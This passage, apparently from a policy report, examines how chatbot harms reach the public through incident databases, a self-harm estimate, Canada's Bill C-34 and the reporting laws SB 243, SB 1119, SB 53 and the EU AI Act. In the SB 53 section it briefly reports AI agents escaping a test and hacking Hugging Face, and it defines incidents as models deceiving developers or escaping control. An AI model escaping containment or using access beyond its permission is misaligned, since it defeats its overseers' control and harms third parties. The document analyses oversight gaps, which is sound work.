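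OpenAI already scans conversations and decides whom to report, which weakens this argument. A law that required companies to report only what their staff had found would not need any new surveillance. But it would give companies a reason to look less carefully, since they couldn't be punished for failing to report what they never saw. Lawmakers could close that loophole by requiring companies to scan, but this would mandate the monitoring Geist fears.

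A narrow duty seems the most defensible, and it could cover only users whom trained staff have banned for violence and still believe may be dangerous. That would avoid most of the false alarms in the example and would probably have covered Van Rootselaar. OpenAI would also have to report some writers of violent fiction to the police, and nobody outside the company knows how many people the duty would affect. Geist's own proposal, a law requiring companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them, would at least help answer that question.

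### What Bill C-34 would do

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill would require the operators of large chatbots to reduce the risk of harmful behaviour, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm bulletin. Its definition of such behaviour covers much of what families have described in lawsuits. The definition includes posing as a human or a doctor, encouraging suicide or serious violence, and using manipulative techniques that lead a user to withdraw from other people or "disconnect from reality".

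Operators would also have to publish safety plans, take emergency measures in a crisis and disclose users' reports of harm. A new Digital Safety Commission could summon witnesses and demand documents. The maximum fine would be 5% of a company's global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater.

The bill doesn't require companies to tell the police about dangerous users. Its chatbot rules mainly concern what the chatbot writes, while OpenAI's failure in June 2025 involved what a user had written. If the Mother Jones extracts are genuine, the bill would cover ChatGPT's alleged advice to Van Rootselaar but not the company's decision not to tell the police about her. The disclosure rule wouldn't have helped either, because it relies on users to report harm, and the only user who saw those conversations was planning the attack.

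Geist (2026) praised the federal government for resisting pressure for mandatory police reporting. The Government of British Columbia (2026) complained that the bill fell short of its request for "a clear national reporting threshold". Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said Marc Miller, the federal minister responsible for the bill, had told her that the government preferred guidelines on what companies should report (Fraser Valley Today, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

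Some critics think the bill will produce police reports anyway. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, posted on a Canadian civil liberties group's website, argues that vague duties and huge fines will push companies to monitor conversations more closely and tell the police more. That seems plausible, because a company that fears a fine over another shooting like Tumbler Ridge has a reason to report anyone who might be dangerous. It would do so without the limits and safeguards that a written duty could include.

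The bill was still awaiting its second reading debate on 23 October, Griffin reported in *‘Waiting too long’* (2026). By 5 December it had reached the House of Commons heritage committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Miller cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill there, but the main arguments in committee are about banning under-16s from social media and how to define hate speech. Miller says he is open to amendments, and the government has the votes to reject any it doesn't like. If the bill passes, the cabinet must still set up the commission and decide how many users a chatbot needs before the rules apply to it.

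## Incident databases built from news stories

Until Bill C-34 or something like it takes effect, anyone who wants to look up past chatbot harms has to use public incident databases. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Both still have some use, but they get most of their material from news stories, which limits the harms they can include.

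### How a story becomes a record

Every record in the AI Incident Database starts with a contributor, who fills in a form with a link to a source, usually a news article, and its text, author and date. An editor then checks whether the database already covers the event. Atherton and McGregor distinguish a report, which is one source document, from an incident ID, which is the editors' short account of one event. A second newspaper's story, a lawsuit or a regulator's response goes in as another report under the same ID, so Adam Raine's death should stay a single incident however many articles cover it.

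The editor also writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, and tags the developer, the system and the people harmed. If a company settles a lawsuit without admitting wrongdoing, the record should still describe it as alleged.

By mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents, according to Mengesha and colleagues. It had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of them, or about 40 each. If a few of them stopped contributing, the number of new incidents would fall even if AI systems were doing as much harm as before. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes a dip in 2022 to limited data collection rather than to a drop in harm.

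The OECD's monitor relies on software instead. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process with four main steps:

1. **Harvesting.** A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. **Classification.** Two OpenAI models sort the events into incidents (actual harm), hazards (potential harm) and unrelated news. They then classify the individual articles, and the event takes whichever label is most common among them.
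3. **Description.** A third OpenAI model writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the country and type of harm. It works from three articles by highly ranked outlets.
4. **Grouping.** The software finds the ten existing entries most similar to the new one, and the model decides whether any of them describe the same event.

OpenAI's software therefore classifies whether a news story about ChatGPT describes a harm. This is an odd arrangement for a public record, though it may not have skewed anything.

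The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards by mid-2026, but the incident count includes duplicates. Event Registry adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become separate events. Chatbot deaths are especially likely to be counted more than once, because the death, the lawsuit, the company's reply and the settlement can be months apart. In September 2026, *Whose Risks Count?* screened the monitor's entries for actual harm and merged the duplicates, which left 6,129 incidents that weren't already in the AI Incident Database or a similar collection, AIAAIC.

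The monitor is fast once a story exists, since it processes events one to four days old. But the public learned of Adam Raine's death 137 days after it happened, so even an entry made the next day would have come 138 days after he died.

The AI Incident Database doesn't add entries on a fixed schedule. Its editors can add a note explaining a long gap between an event and its entry, but they don't have to. The database stores the date of the harm and the date of each source, so a researcher could use it to calculate detection delays. However, when editors can't establish when the harm occurred, they use the date of a lawsuit or, as a last resort, of the article itself. In those cases the calculated delay would be close to zero, as it is in the OECD's entry on Allan Brooks.

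### The self-harm example

Mengesha and colleagues tested how much these databases reveal by asking in how many conversations a year a chatbot encourages, or fails to discourage, American users who talk to it about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They searched both databases for 2024 and 2025, then made a separate estimate from data on how many people use chatbots.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
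| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database: individual cases among them | 2 | 6 |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor: individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 |
| Usage data: conversations at risk | 4 million | 12 million |
| Usage data: failed conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The 12 entries from 2025 in the AI Incident Database included three safety tests, in which nobody was in danger, and three general stories about many users at once, one of which covered OpenAI's own statement about users with suicidal thoughts. Excluding these six entries leaves six cases. The total is far higher if every instance of harm described in the entries is counted. The researchers used a language model to estimate that number and got between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

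Removing repeats and general stories shrank the OECD count even more, from 77 entries to three cases, in which four people had come to harm. Most of the entries described either real cases, often the same ones repeatedly, or chatbots' general tendency to handle the subject badly.

A software change may also have contributed to the jump from eight entries to 77. The OECD switched to its current method in November 2024. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the older system, which worked on English articles and identified the type of harm correctly only 57% of the time. The OECD has been reclassifying its older entries, but if it hadn't finished when Mengesha and colleagues searched, some 2024 cases could have been filed under the wrong type of harm.

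The public record also contains more than three cases. Lawsuits concern at least seven American chatbot users who took their own lives in 2025: Adam Raine, Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking, Joe Ceccanti, Stein-Erik Soelberg and Jonathan Gavalas. Gavalas's case became public only in 2026, which may explain why the search missed it. Four of the others were in the lawsuits of November 2025, which the monitor covers in a single entry. Removing general stories to avoid counting a case twice may exclude entries like this one and leave real deaths uncounted.

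### How the estimate works

The estimate from usage data has the following form:

failed conversations = American users per week × share who show suicidal signs × number of weeks × share of bad replies

For January 2024 it works like this:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users, and about 18% of them were in the United States, which makes roughly 25 million people.
2. ChatGPT received about 75% of the web traffic to the main chatbots, so all the chatbots together had about 34 million American users.
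3. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% a week gives 51,000 people, or about 220,000 conversations in the month if each person had one a week.
4. OpenAI's tests suggest that its default model of the time replied badly in about 60% of difficult conversations about self-harm. That makes about 130,000 failed conversations.

Mengesha and colleagues did this for all 24 months, filling in missing user numbers by assuming steady growth. In their calculation, they lowered the share of bad replies to 20% in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, and to 8% that October, when OpenAI updated it. They publish only the annual totals, but readers can estimate the split within 2025 from their inputs.

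| Period | Conversations at risk | Share of bad replies | Failed conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2024 | 4 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January to July 2025 | 5.2 million | 60% | 3.1 million |
| August and September 2025 | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October to December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
| All of 2025 | 12 million | 33% | 4 million |

The failure rate among conversations at risk fell from 60% to 33%, but the number of these conversations tripled, so total failures rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure is less harmful.

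The annual total of failed conversations rose by two-thirds in 2025, but the model implies that the problem had been shrinking since the summer. On these assumptions, failed conversations climbed to about 600,000 in July and then dropped to about 110,000 in October. December had roughly as many as January 2024, although chatbots had seven times as many American users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a spike and reversal within a year.

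### How far to trust it

The 60% is the weakest number in the calculation. It comes from OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations, so the share of bad replies in ordinary use was probably much lower. If it was a tenth as high in both years, there were 240,000 failed conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, which is the same rate of growth. The best argument for the method is that a constant error cancels out when one year is divided by the other, so the trend can be right even if both totals are badly wrong.

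But some errors change over time. Mengesha and colleagues apply OpenAI's 0.15% to every month since January 2024, although OpenAI measured it only after August 2025, and they apply GPT-4o's test scores to months before that model existed. They also assume that Gemini, Character.AI and every other chatbot had the same kinds of users as ChatGPT and failed as often. That assumption matters more in 2025 than in 2024, because ChatGPT's share of users was falling. Character.AI, which is designed to agree with its users, could easily have failed more often.

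The estimate of 243 million weekly American users in December 2025 also looks too high. Pew found that about half of American adults, or roughly 130 million people, use chatbots. But many people use more than one chatbot, and counting them twice distorts an estimate of conversations less than it would a count of people.

A bigger limitation is that the drop in the failure rate from 60% to 33% comes entirely from the scores OpenAI gave its own models. User numbers only affect how much weight each month gets, so the calculation can't independently confirm that chatbots became safer. Mengesha and colleagues allowed for each harm total to be half or double their estimate, and each exposure total to be 1.5 times too high or too low. With those margins, they put the probability of "mitigating" at only 58.6%, with 31.6% for no clear trend and 9.8% for "escalating", in which conversations become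 more dangerous.

The databases miss a great deal, but comparing the three cases in the OECD monitor with the 4 million failed conversations doesn't show how much, because the first figure counts people who came to harm and the second counts bad replies. One person may receive hundreds of bad replies, and most people who receive one may come to no physical harm.

Connecting the two requires knowing how often a failed conversation contributes to a death. If, for illustration, it happened once in 100,000 conversations, there would have been 40 deaths in 2025, and three cases would be a small fraction of them. If it happened once in a million, there would have been four, and the monitor would have caught most of them. Nobody knows which rate is closer, so the database count remains a lower bound on deaths and injuries and provides almost no information about conversations.

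Mengesha and colleagues conclude that studying a harm this private requires surveys and company data rather than incident reports.

### What the records leave out

Dependence on a chatbot is probably the largest coverage gap. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* draws its 1,331 incidents involving children from the OECD monitor (1,143), AIAAIC (141) and the AI Incident Database (47). Sexualised depictions were the main harm to the child in 316 incidents and sexual exploitation in another 131, together a third of the collection. Addiction or compulsive use was the main harm in only 79, including incidents involving products other than chatbots. Yet 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions in spring 2025, according to a survey cited by Mengesha and colleagues. Many of those teenagers may be fine, but the number who aren't must be far higher than the 79 incidents recorded worldwide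 over more than a decade.

The researchers gave each incident only one label for the harm to the child, which hides some of the dependence that the databases did pick up. Sewell Setzer was attached to a Character.AI chatbot for months, but his case is labeled as loss of life, and his dependence appears only under the cause. This is a reasonable way to classify a death, but someone who counted the harm labels would find dependence mainly in cases where nothing worse had happened, which are also the cases least likely to make the news.

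Atherton and McGregor tell database editors to file a general pattern as an "issue" unless they can tie it to a specific event, but a teenager's gradual withdrawal from friends may never involve one. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes how hard it is to record harms that have no clear start or end, or that one system causes repeatedly, in many people. The database can link similar events as "variants", but somebody still has to report each one.

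News coverage explains much of this gap. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected English-language articles about AI from outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and used a language model to sort the harms in them into seven categories. The category that includes over-reliance and unsafe use appeared least often, in 9.3% of articles.

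That figure is probably out of date. The articles run from January 2022 to October 2024, the month Setzer's mother sued, so they predate nearly all the reporting on chatbot delusions. The researchers also could download only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they selected, partly because of paywalls. The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, which did much of the important reporting on chatbots, both have paywalls. Still, a database compiled from the news of those years would have been little help to anyone worried about dependence.

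Coverage also varies by country. South African outlets wrote about AI's economic and environmental risks in 44.6% of their articles and Israeli outlets in 25.1%. If a database holds more incidents of one kind from one country than from another, the reason might be that editors in the first country find them more interesting.

The articles from all six countries were in English, and the study of children's incidents also relies mainly on English sources. Its researchers didn't record where each incident took place, so they can't measure how underrepresented other regions are. Some contributors to the AI Incident Database use translation software to search for foreign stories, but this can't help in countries where reporters don't cover chatbots or aren't free to.

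Little-known apps are harder still. A reporter who writes about ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of potential readers, but a companion app with 50,000 users would have to do something shocking to get the same attention. One might hope that companies' own disclosures would fill the gap. *Whose Risks Count?* tested this by comparing incidents with the risks that companies describe to investors in filings with the American Securities and Exchange Commission. For the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after, it found that:

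- half involved a type of risk that the company had never disclosed;
- the filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information;
- companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

The public may learn very little even when a company discloses a risk. In November 2024, Google's Gemini told a student to die. The study counts this incident as covered because filings by Google's parent, Alphabet, warned of that type of harm both before and after it happened. A warning can count without mentioning the student or even the product. In a sample of covered incidents, the researchers found that almost half the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

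These filings exist to inform investors, so they understandably leave out harms that cost the company nothing. But they can't replace reports of harm to users, and the maker of a small companion app usually isn't publicly traded, so it doesn't file them.

None of the 1,331 incidents includes a child's own account. A parent can describe in a lawsuit what a chatbot wrote and what happened afterwards, but often learned of the conversation only after it was over. The child might have said why the chatbot was appealing, or what would have made it easier to stop.

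### Could databases replace the press?

Incident databases are more useful than their incomplete counts suggest. Without one, a reader who wants every known case of a chatbot encouraging self-harm would have to search hundreds of outlets, some behind paywalls. A database collects the cases and preserves the text of articles that might disappear. Its editors apply one definition to stories that use words like "harm" and "psychosis" loosely, and they can attach a later investigation or court ruling to the original event. The study of children's incidents would have taken far longer without the three collections it drew on.

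The two databases are hard to compare. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched both for harms to workers and found 600 incidents in the OECD monitor and 57 in the AI Incident Database. Much of the difference comes from the method, because the monitor has a generously applied label for workers, while Ledford had to search the other database by keyword and discard more than half the results. Still, a policymaker's idea of the problem would depend heavily on which database they consulted. Chatbot harms may be similarly hard to measure. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, told TIME that the AI Incident Database lumps different technologies together in a way that makes trends very difficult to see.

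Trends in the monitor also need careful interpretation. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, groups entries into 14 themes, including child safety and health, and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage is increasing, intermittent or declining. Because these shares measure media attention, the share for child safety could fall while more children come to harm if deepfakes dominate the news for a year. In a conference presentation, the OECD reported that the number of incidents was rising but that they made up a stable share of all the AI news it detected. This pattern would be expected if newspapers were just writing more about AI, but it doesn't rule out a real increase in harm.

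A database can't record a harm until somebody finds it. Neither the OECD monitor nor the AI Incident Database has anyone who reads a 3,000-page conversation, persuades a grieving family to talk or asks Meta why its rules allow romantic chats with children. The OECD states that it doesn't independently verify information from third parties, and the AI Incident Database's editors record allegations without ruling on them. If newspapers stopped covering chatbots, the OECD monitor in its present form would soon have no new chatbot incidents to add. The AI Incident Database would do somewhat better, because it also accepts court filings, regulators' notices and social media posts. Even so, Daniel Atherton, who edits it, told TIME that all the world's reporting is "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms".

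So databases make reporters' discoveries more useful, but they can't replace the press in discovering harms. They could help more if they stated more clearly where each case came from. The researchers who studied the children's incidents didn't record whether each one came to light through journalism, a regulator, a school or a company, and they recommend doing so in future. They add that if investigative journalism proved to be the main source, this would itself be a governance problem, because society would depend on a small number of specialised reporters.

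### What direct reports would change

Databases could depend less on the press if people sent evidence to them directly. Anyone can submit to the AI Incident Database, but the form asks for the web address of a source. A mother who finds disturbing messages on her son's phone therefore has to post them online, sue or talk to a reporter first. The OECD is developing an open submission process and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

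Users and relatives would be the best source for harms that develop slowly and for obscure apps, because they can report without an editor finding their story interesting. The 185 reports that the Human Line Project gathered suggest that many would be willing to write in. A well-designed form with privacy safeguards might also let teenagers describe their experiences in their own words. But people who are still deluded would rarely report their own cases.

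Clinicians could report some cases where people don't recognise their own problem. Doctors could have reported the 38 Danish patients as they came in, for example, with a diagnosis and medical history, which news stories usually lack. But they would need a way to report cases without identifying the patients.

Companies could contribute the most to an incident database, because their user numbers would let it convert incident counts into rates. But the figure of under 2% suggests that they are the least likely to volunteer information, since honest reports could hurt them in the press and in court.

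Direct reports would also be hard to handle in large numbers. If one in 1,000 of the roughly 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning on ChatGPT each week sent in a report, the AI Incident Database would receive 1,200 a week. Within five weeks, these reports would outnumber all the submissions it had received by mid-2026. Editors would have to label direct reports and count them separately from news stories, so that nobody mistook the increase in reports for a rise in harm.

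Somebody would also have to check private reports. When a contributor submits a newspaper article today, a reporter has usually spoken to the family, read at least some of the messages and asked the company for its side. A private report comes with none of that work done. A database that accepted thousands of them would need staff who could examine chat logs, contact doctors and question companies, which would not have to answer.

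## Laws that require companies to report

The operators of an incident database can ask a company for evidence, but only a law can make the company provide it. *Mandatory reporting* is a company's legal duty to tell an authority about defined incidents by a deadline. California, New York and the European Union all have laws that require some reporting, and California alone has three that could apply to a chatbot's maker. None of these laws requires a company to tell the public that a particular user was harmed.

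### Who must report what

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, applies to "companion chatbots", meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). In *Adam's Law*, a law firm's guide, Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude that this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots, because a system only has to be capable of companionship, not designed for it. ChatGPT seems to qualify, since it remembers past conversations and at least one user fell in love with a character in it.

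From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. They must also describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026, according to *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (Brinsa, 2026). The enacted text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies whose chatbots are open to children to hire an independent auditor every two years and send the Attorney General a summary. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, but it doesn't have to report the incident to any public authority.

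Earlier versions of the bill would have given outsiders more information. The March version would have given researchers access to anonymised audit data, according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the June version would still have let outsiders read the reports that other people had sent to a company, and would have required the Attorney General to publish findings every year. Lawmakers had removed all of these provisions by September, although GovBuddy's summary of the law still lists the annual report as a requirement.

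A parallel bill, AB 2023, would have given the public summaries of incident reports, but it did not pass. The Senate moved it to the inactive file on 30 August, according to CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026).

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover *frontier models*, the most powerful AI models, and are mainly about catastrophes. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers later amended it to follow California's law closely. Illinois has since passed a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

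The European Union's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI used to select job applicants or to control critical infrastructure. Article 55 covers general-purpose models powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", which should include the models behind the leading chatbots. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet the second duty. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Article 55 applies to companies whether or not they sign.

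| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | None; the report is annual | Yearly | Office of Suicide Prevention | Data from the reports, online | Reports from July 2027 |
| SB 1119 | Operators that admit children | A completed audit | 30 business days | Attorney General | A high-level summary | Most duties from July 2027; first audits due by January 2029 |
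| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour duty, a suitable authority such as the police | Anonymised, combined information in a yearly report to the legislature | Yes |
| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report by that office | From January 2027 |
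| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A "serious incident" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a major infrastructure failure | The authority in the country where it happened | Nothing required | In practice, from December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office | Nothing required | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

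Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but that year the EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 covers no systems until those rules apply. The EU didn't postpone Article 55, but models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This exempted GPT-4o until OpenAI discontinued it in February 2026.

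### Totals, incidents and procedures

Companies can report totals, individual incidents or their safety procedures, and each type of report answers a different question.

A total can show how common a problem is only if it counts the right thing. SB 243 requires companies to report crisis referrals, which measure how the chatbot responds to a problem rather than how often the problem occurs. Suppose two chatbots each have 100,000 conversations a year in which someone mentions suicide. One refers the person to a crisis line in 90% of those conversations and the other in 30%. The more careful company would report 90,000 referrals and the less careful one 30,000, so the less careful one would look three times safer.

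The count also doesn't show how many people received referrals. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, so he alone could have added more than 100 to the total. If ChatGPT gave one referral a week to each of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning in October 2025, OpenAI would report a total of about 62 million referrals a year.

Converting these counts into rates requires the number of users or conversations, but the law limits the reports to "only the information listed", which includes neither. Two weeks after Newsom signed the law, OpenAI voluntarily published more useful figures when it estimated the share of its users who showed suicidal signs. SB 243 will at least force every company to publish something every year, including companies that have never published anything. The reports would be much more useful if they also included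 the number of conversations in which the company detected suicidal signs and the total number of conversations.

An incident report describes one event in detail, so it can reveal a harm that nobody had thought to count. It depends on the legal definition of an incident, though, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) shows how narrow that can be. A "critical safety incident" under that law is one of four things:

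- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or steals or changes them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. To count as catastrophic, the risk must be of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime largely on its own.
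- Developers or users lose control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. California said the hack didn't meet the threshold for reporting under SB 53, the state's first AI safety law (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). If the law doesn't require companies to report a hack by runaway AI, which it was meant to address, it is even less likely to require them to report a teenager's private conversations with a chatbot.

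Reports on safety procedures set out what a company intends to do. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and fines them up to $1 million if they don't follow them. Outsiders can then check a company's conduct against its promises. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to. The group could make that allegation without a leak because the commitment was public.

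But published procedures can be vague. SB 1119 requires only a "high-level description" of how a company protects children. Meta's leaked standards alarmed people because they contained sample replies, which a company could leave out of an honest two-page description of its policy.

### What an incident report should contain

SB 53 tells the Office of Emergency Services to create a reporting form with four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. That may be enough to alert an official, but nobody could investigate a chatbot death with it. An investigator would need at least:

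- the dates of the conversations, of the harm, and of the company's first automated flag, to establish how long the company had the evidence;
- the exact version of the model and its settings, since A/B tests and the memory feature mean that two users may not get the same chatbot;
- the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies;
- a list of which messages the company's software flagged, whether a person read them, and what that person decided;
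- evidence of the outcome from somebody other than the company, such as a doctor or coroner;
- the number of people who used the same version, to estimate how many others were exposed.

The European code comes much closer to this list. Companies must report the start and end dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and their response. They must also analyse the root cause, including what the user typed, what the model wrote and which safeguards failed, and mention related near misses. A report on Allan Brooks that met this standard would have contained most of what The New York Times spent weeks working out. But the code doesn't require companies to disclose how long they had the evidence before they acted, which was the main question in Tumbler Ridge.

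SB 1119's duty to preserve records also matters to investigators. The company must keep the conversations in a "usable and exportable form" and can't delete the child's account while it holds them. This should prevent the loss of the best evidence in a case, although someone still has to request it.

All the deadlines for reporting incidents share a weakness, which is that they start when the company learns of the incident. SB 53 gives the company 15 days from "discovering" it. If nobody read the messages that OpenAI's software allegedly flagged in Adam Raine's case, OpenAI could argue that it had discovered nothing. The 15 days could then begin months after the harm.

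### Testing the laws against five cases

The table below shows whether each law would have brought five of the earlier cases to light if it had been fully in force at the time. It assumes that the companies obeyed the law and that the law covered their chatbots. The table omits Article 73 because it would have revealed none of the cases, since a general-purpose or companion chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system under the AI Act. The RAISE Act shares a column with SB 53 because they define an incident so similarly, and the section numbers in that column refer to SB 53.

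| Case | SB 243 | SB 1119 | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattering update | No: §22603(a) counts only crisis referrals | Unlikely: §21812(a) requires a risk assessment before release, but not its publication | No: nothing in §22757.11(d) covers flattery | No: no "serious incident" under Article 3(49) |
| The delusion cases | No: §22603(a) covers only suicide and self-harm | No for adults: §21810.5(a) defines a child as under 18 | No: §22757.11(c) requires a single incident that endangers more than 50 people | Possibly, in confidence: Article 3(49)(a) covers serious harm to health |
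| Adam Raine's death | Only within a total: §22603(b) bars any identifying details | Not to an authority: §21812.5 requires notice to a parent | Almost certainly not: under §22757.11(d)(3), a single death counts only after a "loss of control" | Probably, in confidence: Article 3(49)(a) covers deaths |
| Meta's rules on romantic chats | No: §22603(a) covers only procedures on suicide | Probably, through an audit: §21814(a)(4) covers departures from the law | No: §22757.12(a) covers only plans for catastrophic risks | No: a written rule is not an incident under Article 3(49) |
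| The Tumbler Ridge flag | No: §22603(a) covers only suicide and self-harm | No: §21812(d)(1)(B) covers threats of suicide and self-harm, not violence to others | No: the 24-hour duty in §22757.13(c)(2) applies only to critical safety incidents | Not before the attack: Article 3(49) requires actual harm |

None of the 20 answers is a clear yes, and the most promising ones lead to a confidential report or an audit. It is not certain in any of the cases that the public would have learned anything sooner.

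SB 1119 might have stopped the flattering update without revealing it. OpenAI would have had to assess the risk to children before releasing any version that materially changed ChatGPT's performance, and the law requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from using excessive flattery with children. If OpenAI had found an increased risk, it would have needed an audit before the release. But it would probably have found nothing wrong if it had relied on the tests it was already using.

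Most of the people in the delusion cases were adults, so SB 1119 wouldn't have protected them. Article 55 might have, because the European code explicitly includes serious harm to mental health, and Jacob Irwin was hospitalized. OpenAI would have had 15 days to report once it knew of such a case. But a conversation usually stops when the user goes into hospital, and the company may never learn why. Brooks told OpenAI himself, but he wasn't hospitalized, so OpenAI could have decided that the harm to him wasn't serious enough to report. In late 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI developers about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", but no American law in the table requires a company to report a delusion.

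The answer for Adam Raine is the most surprising, given the law's name. SB 1119 requires a company to notify a parent when it knows of a child's death or serious self-harm "based on the child user's conversations" with the chatbot. This could mean that the company learns of the harm from the conversations, but a child can't report their own death to the chatbot. It could also mean that the conversations caused the harm, which OpenAI denies in Adam's case. Under either reading, any notice would have told his parents of a death they already knew about.

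A different part of the law could have helped Adam while he was alive. If a company decides that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide, it must either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. OpenAI says ChatGPT had already pointed Adam towards help repeatedly, so the company could have complied by adding a button that connected him to a crisis line, and his parents might still have known nothing.

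Under Article 55, OpenAI would have had ten days to report the death to the AI Office once it knew of ChatGPT's involvement. A company must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model contributed, so OpenAI might have had to report even if it denied responsibility in court. Article 55 also doesn't require the harm to occur in the EU, though OpenAI might argue that European officials have no authority over a death in California. Nobody has shown when OpenAI learned that Adam had died. If it first learned of his death from his parents' lawsuit, its report would have come after the news coverage.

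SB 1119 works best in the case of Meta's rules. It requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from expressing romantic interest in a child, so a policy that allowed this would have been illegal. An auditor must get all the documents reasonably necessary for the audit, and the summary for the Attorney General must describe material departures from the law. An auditor would probably have asked for the 200-page standards early, though Meta's lawyers would more likely have deleted the offending passages before the audit. That would have protected children just as well, but the public would not have learned that the rules had existed.

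The audits also have weaknesses. Companies choose and pay their auditors, though they can't make payment depend on the result. Companies can also restrict what auditors copy or write down. The full report stays confidential even if the Attorney General obtains it. SB 1119 has two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a separate law about AI auditors, which passed in September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Both require the same summary.

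No law in the table would have required OpenAI to tell anyone about the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025. SB 1119's crisis rules wouldn't have applied even if the user was still under 18 then, because they cover children who may hurt themselves. Canada's Bill C-34 wouldn't have required a police referral either. After the attack, Article 55 would probably have required OpenAI to file a report within ten days if it suspected that ChatGPT had contributed, and The Wall Street Journal told the public about the account on the tenth day.

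### The case for a public register

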